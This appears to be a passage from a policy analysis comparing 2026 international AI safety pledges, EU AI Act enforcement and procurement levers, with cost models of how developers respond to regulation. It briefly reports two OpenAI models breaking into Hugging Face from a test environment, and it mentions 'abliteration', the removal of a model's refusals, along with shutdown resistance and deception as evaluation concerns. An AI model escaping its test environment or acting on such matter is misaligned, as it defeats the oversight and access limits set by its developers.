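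- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The later list leaves out the Tokyo company Sakana AI without explanation. The wording also differs slightly, since the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not.

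| Who | Promise | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline, and nobody has the job of writing it |
| All signatories | Publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository | Only results that are not sensitive |
| All signatories | Ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
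| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No minimum content or timetable |
| Developers | Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | Where appropriate, and consistent with existing arrangements |
| Developers | Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns must have reasonable grounds |

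The shutdown promise has little value for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone edits a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they did not promise any particular remedy.

The promise to support independent testing is also weak. Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 two months earlier, and it could probably refuse again without breaking the promise, because it can decide what is appropriate.

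The promise of strict compliance currently adds little in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where EU law already applies, or in Britain, Canada and Japan, where there is not yet much to comply with. It could matter more if the British, Canadian and Japanese authorities recognised the same reporting format or testing procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to follow such standards, so refusing would be embarrassing even if it weren't illegal.

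The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. That criticism seems fair, because the signatories did not agree on any common limits on risk.

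The two coalitions also overlap only partly. Five of the nine Paris states had signed the September Call. The European Commission, which has the strongest legal powers over developers, is on the first list but not the second. South Korea and the United States are the only Network members on neither list.

### What had followed by December

There seems to be no sign yet of the common framework or the public repository. The clearest follow-up between signatories is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November. The two governments will explore sharing their methods for testing advanced models and working together on international standards. They state that the document creates no rights or obligations.

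Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would fill the largest gap in the two texts but would be much harder to reach.

In early December, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The ten principles include keeping humans in control and building models that are safe, honest and transparent. The signatories included Google, which had not signed in Paris. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

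The White House has gone further in setting deadlines. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point commitment on internal controls and independent audits. In December, the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on dates. According to LaCasse, companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027.

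Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one of these deadlines, but the American commitment has a timetable and includes the three big developers missing from Paris. If the companies meet the deadlines, their practices may become the starting point for any later international text, much as CAISI's draft did in the Network.

### How the texts compare with the GSM memorandum

The operators' 1987 memorandum also lacked legal sanctions, so the absence of penalties doesn't by itself make the newer texts useless, though they are weaker than the memorandum in other ways.

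| | GSM memorandum | September Call | Paris Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named parties | 14 operators and the British trade department | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission | Nine states and nine companies |
| Dated obligations | Open networks in 1991 | None | None |
| Purchasing power | Signatories would buy the equipment | No promise to buy | No promise to buy |
| Specification | Main design agreed, details still in progress | None | A promise to develop a framework |

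The Paris text improves on the September one by naming as parties some of the companies that would have to change their behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI can carry out most of what they promised without waiting for a government.

The most serious gap is probably the lack of a specification. The GSM operators had settled on a radio design when they signed. The Paris signatories have not chosen a test, a reporting format or a committee to write them, so a government that wanted to put the declaration into its purchasing contracts now would not know what to require.

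The lack of purchasing commitments is easier to fix. The Paris signatories write that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety, and buying only from developers that meet a standard would be such an incentive.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

The September leaders asked for mandatory testing, but hardly any of their countries require it. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original text of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and sorted the individual provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

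The 101 documents contained 382 provisions. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions, or about 84, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves.

The EU clearly imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and South Korea at least arguably does too. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but in their detailed results they count Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as a second binding duty that reaches whoever built the model. The Korean law applies to a broad category of AI businesses, which may explain the inconsistency.

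Seven countries in the study had signed the September Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None had a national law requiring developers to evaluate their models, though EU law applies in Germany. Kenya has a bill that would impose such duties. South Africa had no provision in any of the four areas after it withdrew its draft AI policy in April. South Korea, the only country outside the EU that may have a binding duty, signed neither text.

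The study also found 27 provisions on incident reporting, but none outside the EU places a binding duty on a model provider. Eleven jurisdictions have a government testing body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. UK AISI, for example, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The figures come from a sample that Schwab and colleagues did not choose at random and that excludes Norway and Finland. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. Their counts don't show how much each provision matters, and they did not check whether anyone obeys the provisions. An expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though it isn't law.

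These limits probably don't change the main conclusion, because showing that a legal duty doesn't exist is easier than measuring the strength of one that does. Governments can also close the gaps domestically. Without waiting for the G20, Britain could give UK AISI a legal right to examine models that developers sell there.

### What EU law can require

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk, do adversarial testing and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act does not require an outside evaluator to do the testing.

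*欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it, order a developer to correct a problem, and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

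The other instruments have very different legal status:

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Whom it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers that offer models on the EU market |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, finished in 2025 | Companies that signed it |
| Harmonised standard for general-purpose models | None existed as of summer | Nobody yet |
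| South Korea's Framework Act and decree | Binding, from 2025 and 2026 | AI businesses, including developers |
| Japan's guideline on buying generative AI | Guidance, from 2026 | Companies that sell to the government |

The Code of Practice is much more detailed than the Act. Its safety chapter covers risks such as loss of control and help with making biological or nuclear weapons. Developers can use the Code to show how they comply with the Act, but only a harmonised standard would give them a legal presumption that they do. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. Schwab and colleagues point out that the most detailed rules they found for models therefore bind only the companies that chose to sign.

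A coalition that wanted its testing method to have legal force could try to get it into a harmonised standard. But JTC 21 is already late with the standards for high-risk systems, and only EU countries could count on the standard applying at home. Getting the method into the next version of the Code would probably be quicker, but would give it weaker legal force.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The Commission does not seem to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market.

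A small staff may limit the EU's enforcement of the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The unit can hire contractors, and METR already has a contract to help it assess loss of control. But the unit still depends heavily on what developers report. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

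### Can regulation from outside constrain frontier developers?

Anton Leicht thinks middle powers are wasting their effort on this kind of law. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the AI Act and that political pressure makes enforcement against frontier developers fragile. He also argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Europe could once regulate foreign technology companies while few politicians abroad were paying attention, but AI now gets too much attention for that. He concludes that trying to constrain frontier development from outside has become counterproductive, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

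The American government has provided plenty of evidence for this argument. Duball describes the September commitment as a decision to stick with self-regulation. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". American trade pressure also succeeded against telecom standards, leading China to postpone WAPI and Korea to allow Qualcomm's software.

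But the point about delays applies more to some parts of the AI Act than to others. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. American opinion is also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris although their government did not, and both have recently published proposals for regulation. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates has asked Congress for a separate AI regulator. This is closer to the GSM case, in which Siemens and SEL wanted different things, than to a strong side united against any rules.

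EU rules might also affect models used elsewhere. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, changed how companies handled data outside the EU, an example of what scholars call the Brussels effect. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to comply, and many then used the same systems worldwide because running a second, weaker version would have saved them nothing.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph (2026) argues that AI companies can more easily vary their compliance by market. A developer can offer the same model everywhere but give European customers full risk documentation and other customers the minimum. The expensive part, training the model, is already done. Christoph allows that frontier models may be an exception because safety rules may require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies these requirements early enough.

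Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories will follow the Code of Practice everywhere because its safety measures apply to the whole model, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

An example shows when each side is right. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year, €4 billion of it in the EU. A safety rule requires an extra month of work before release, and the delay costs 5% of annual revenue in each market where it applies.

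| Developer's choice | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Delay the release everywhere | €1 billion |
| Delay the release only in the EU | €200 million |
| Ignore the rule and pay the maximum fine | €600 million |
| Leave the EU | €4 billion a year |

The developer would delay its release only in the EU. The fine is high enough to make it comply there, and the threat of losing the market is an even stronger incentive, but neither gives it a reason to wait anywhere else. Europeans would get a safer model a month late, and someone elsewhere could still use the untested version to launch a cyberattack that harms them.

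Now suppose that the rule requires a change to the model that also costs 5% of revenue wherever the developer sells the changed version. Selling it only in the EU again costs €200 million, plus whatever it costs to maintain a second model. If that is more than €800 million, the developer will change the model everywhere, as Iradukunda expects. If it is less, the developer will sell the changed version only in the EU, as Christoph expects.

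Frontier developers may often be able to stay below that figure, because they can restrict a model for some customers without training a new one, as Anthropic did with Fable. They can therefore easily confine the effects of a rule about filters or monitoring to Europe, but would find this much harder with a rule about what goes into training data.

Testing is somewhere in between. When a developer tests a model for the EU, the results apply in every market, and releasing the model elsewhere after finding a serious danger would look bad. But the release would still be legal in most countries, so the rule would more reliably inform developers of dangers than stop them from releasing the model elsewhere.

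A larger coalition would improve these odds a little. If other middle powers that account for another €3 billion of the developer's revenue adopted exactly the same rule, limiting the change to those markets and the EU would cost €350 million plus the cost of a second model. The developer would then change the model everywhere if a second one cost more than €650 million. If each country instead required a slightly different change, a larger coalition would mostly add to the developer's costs.

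### What governments could do as customers

Public procurement is probably the quickest way for a country without an AI law to make a safety standard binding, because a government can set conditions in its own contracts without legislation. Japan already does this through its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, which uses check sheets to require testing and verification before release and again after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that covers whether a system will resist being shut down and whether it deceives people.

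Governments can also influence AI developers through customers they regulate. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial supervisors has unusual force, because banks expect their supervisor to ask about it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A developer that wants to sell to those firms has to cooperate with the reviews.

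But governments buy only a small part of what AI developers sell, whereas the GSM operators were the whole European market for network equipment. In the example above, suppose public buyers in the coalition account for 2% of the developer's revenue, or €400 million a year. The threat of losing those contracts would easily persuade the developer to fill in a shared incident report form or pay for a €50 million independent evaluation, but not to accept a delay that cost it €1 billion.

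The Paris signatories could start with something of that size. They would need to agree on one short document, such as a standard test report, and require it in their contracts from a set date. Any developer that wanted those contracts would have to comply, including Google, Meta and xAI, which did not sign in Paris.
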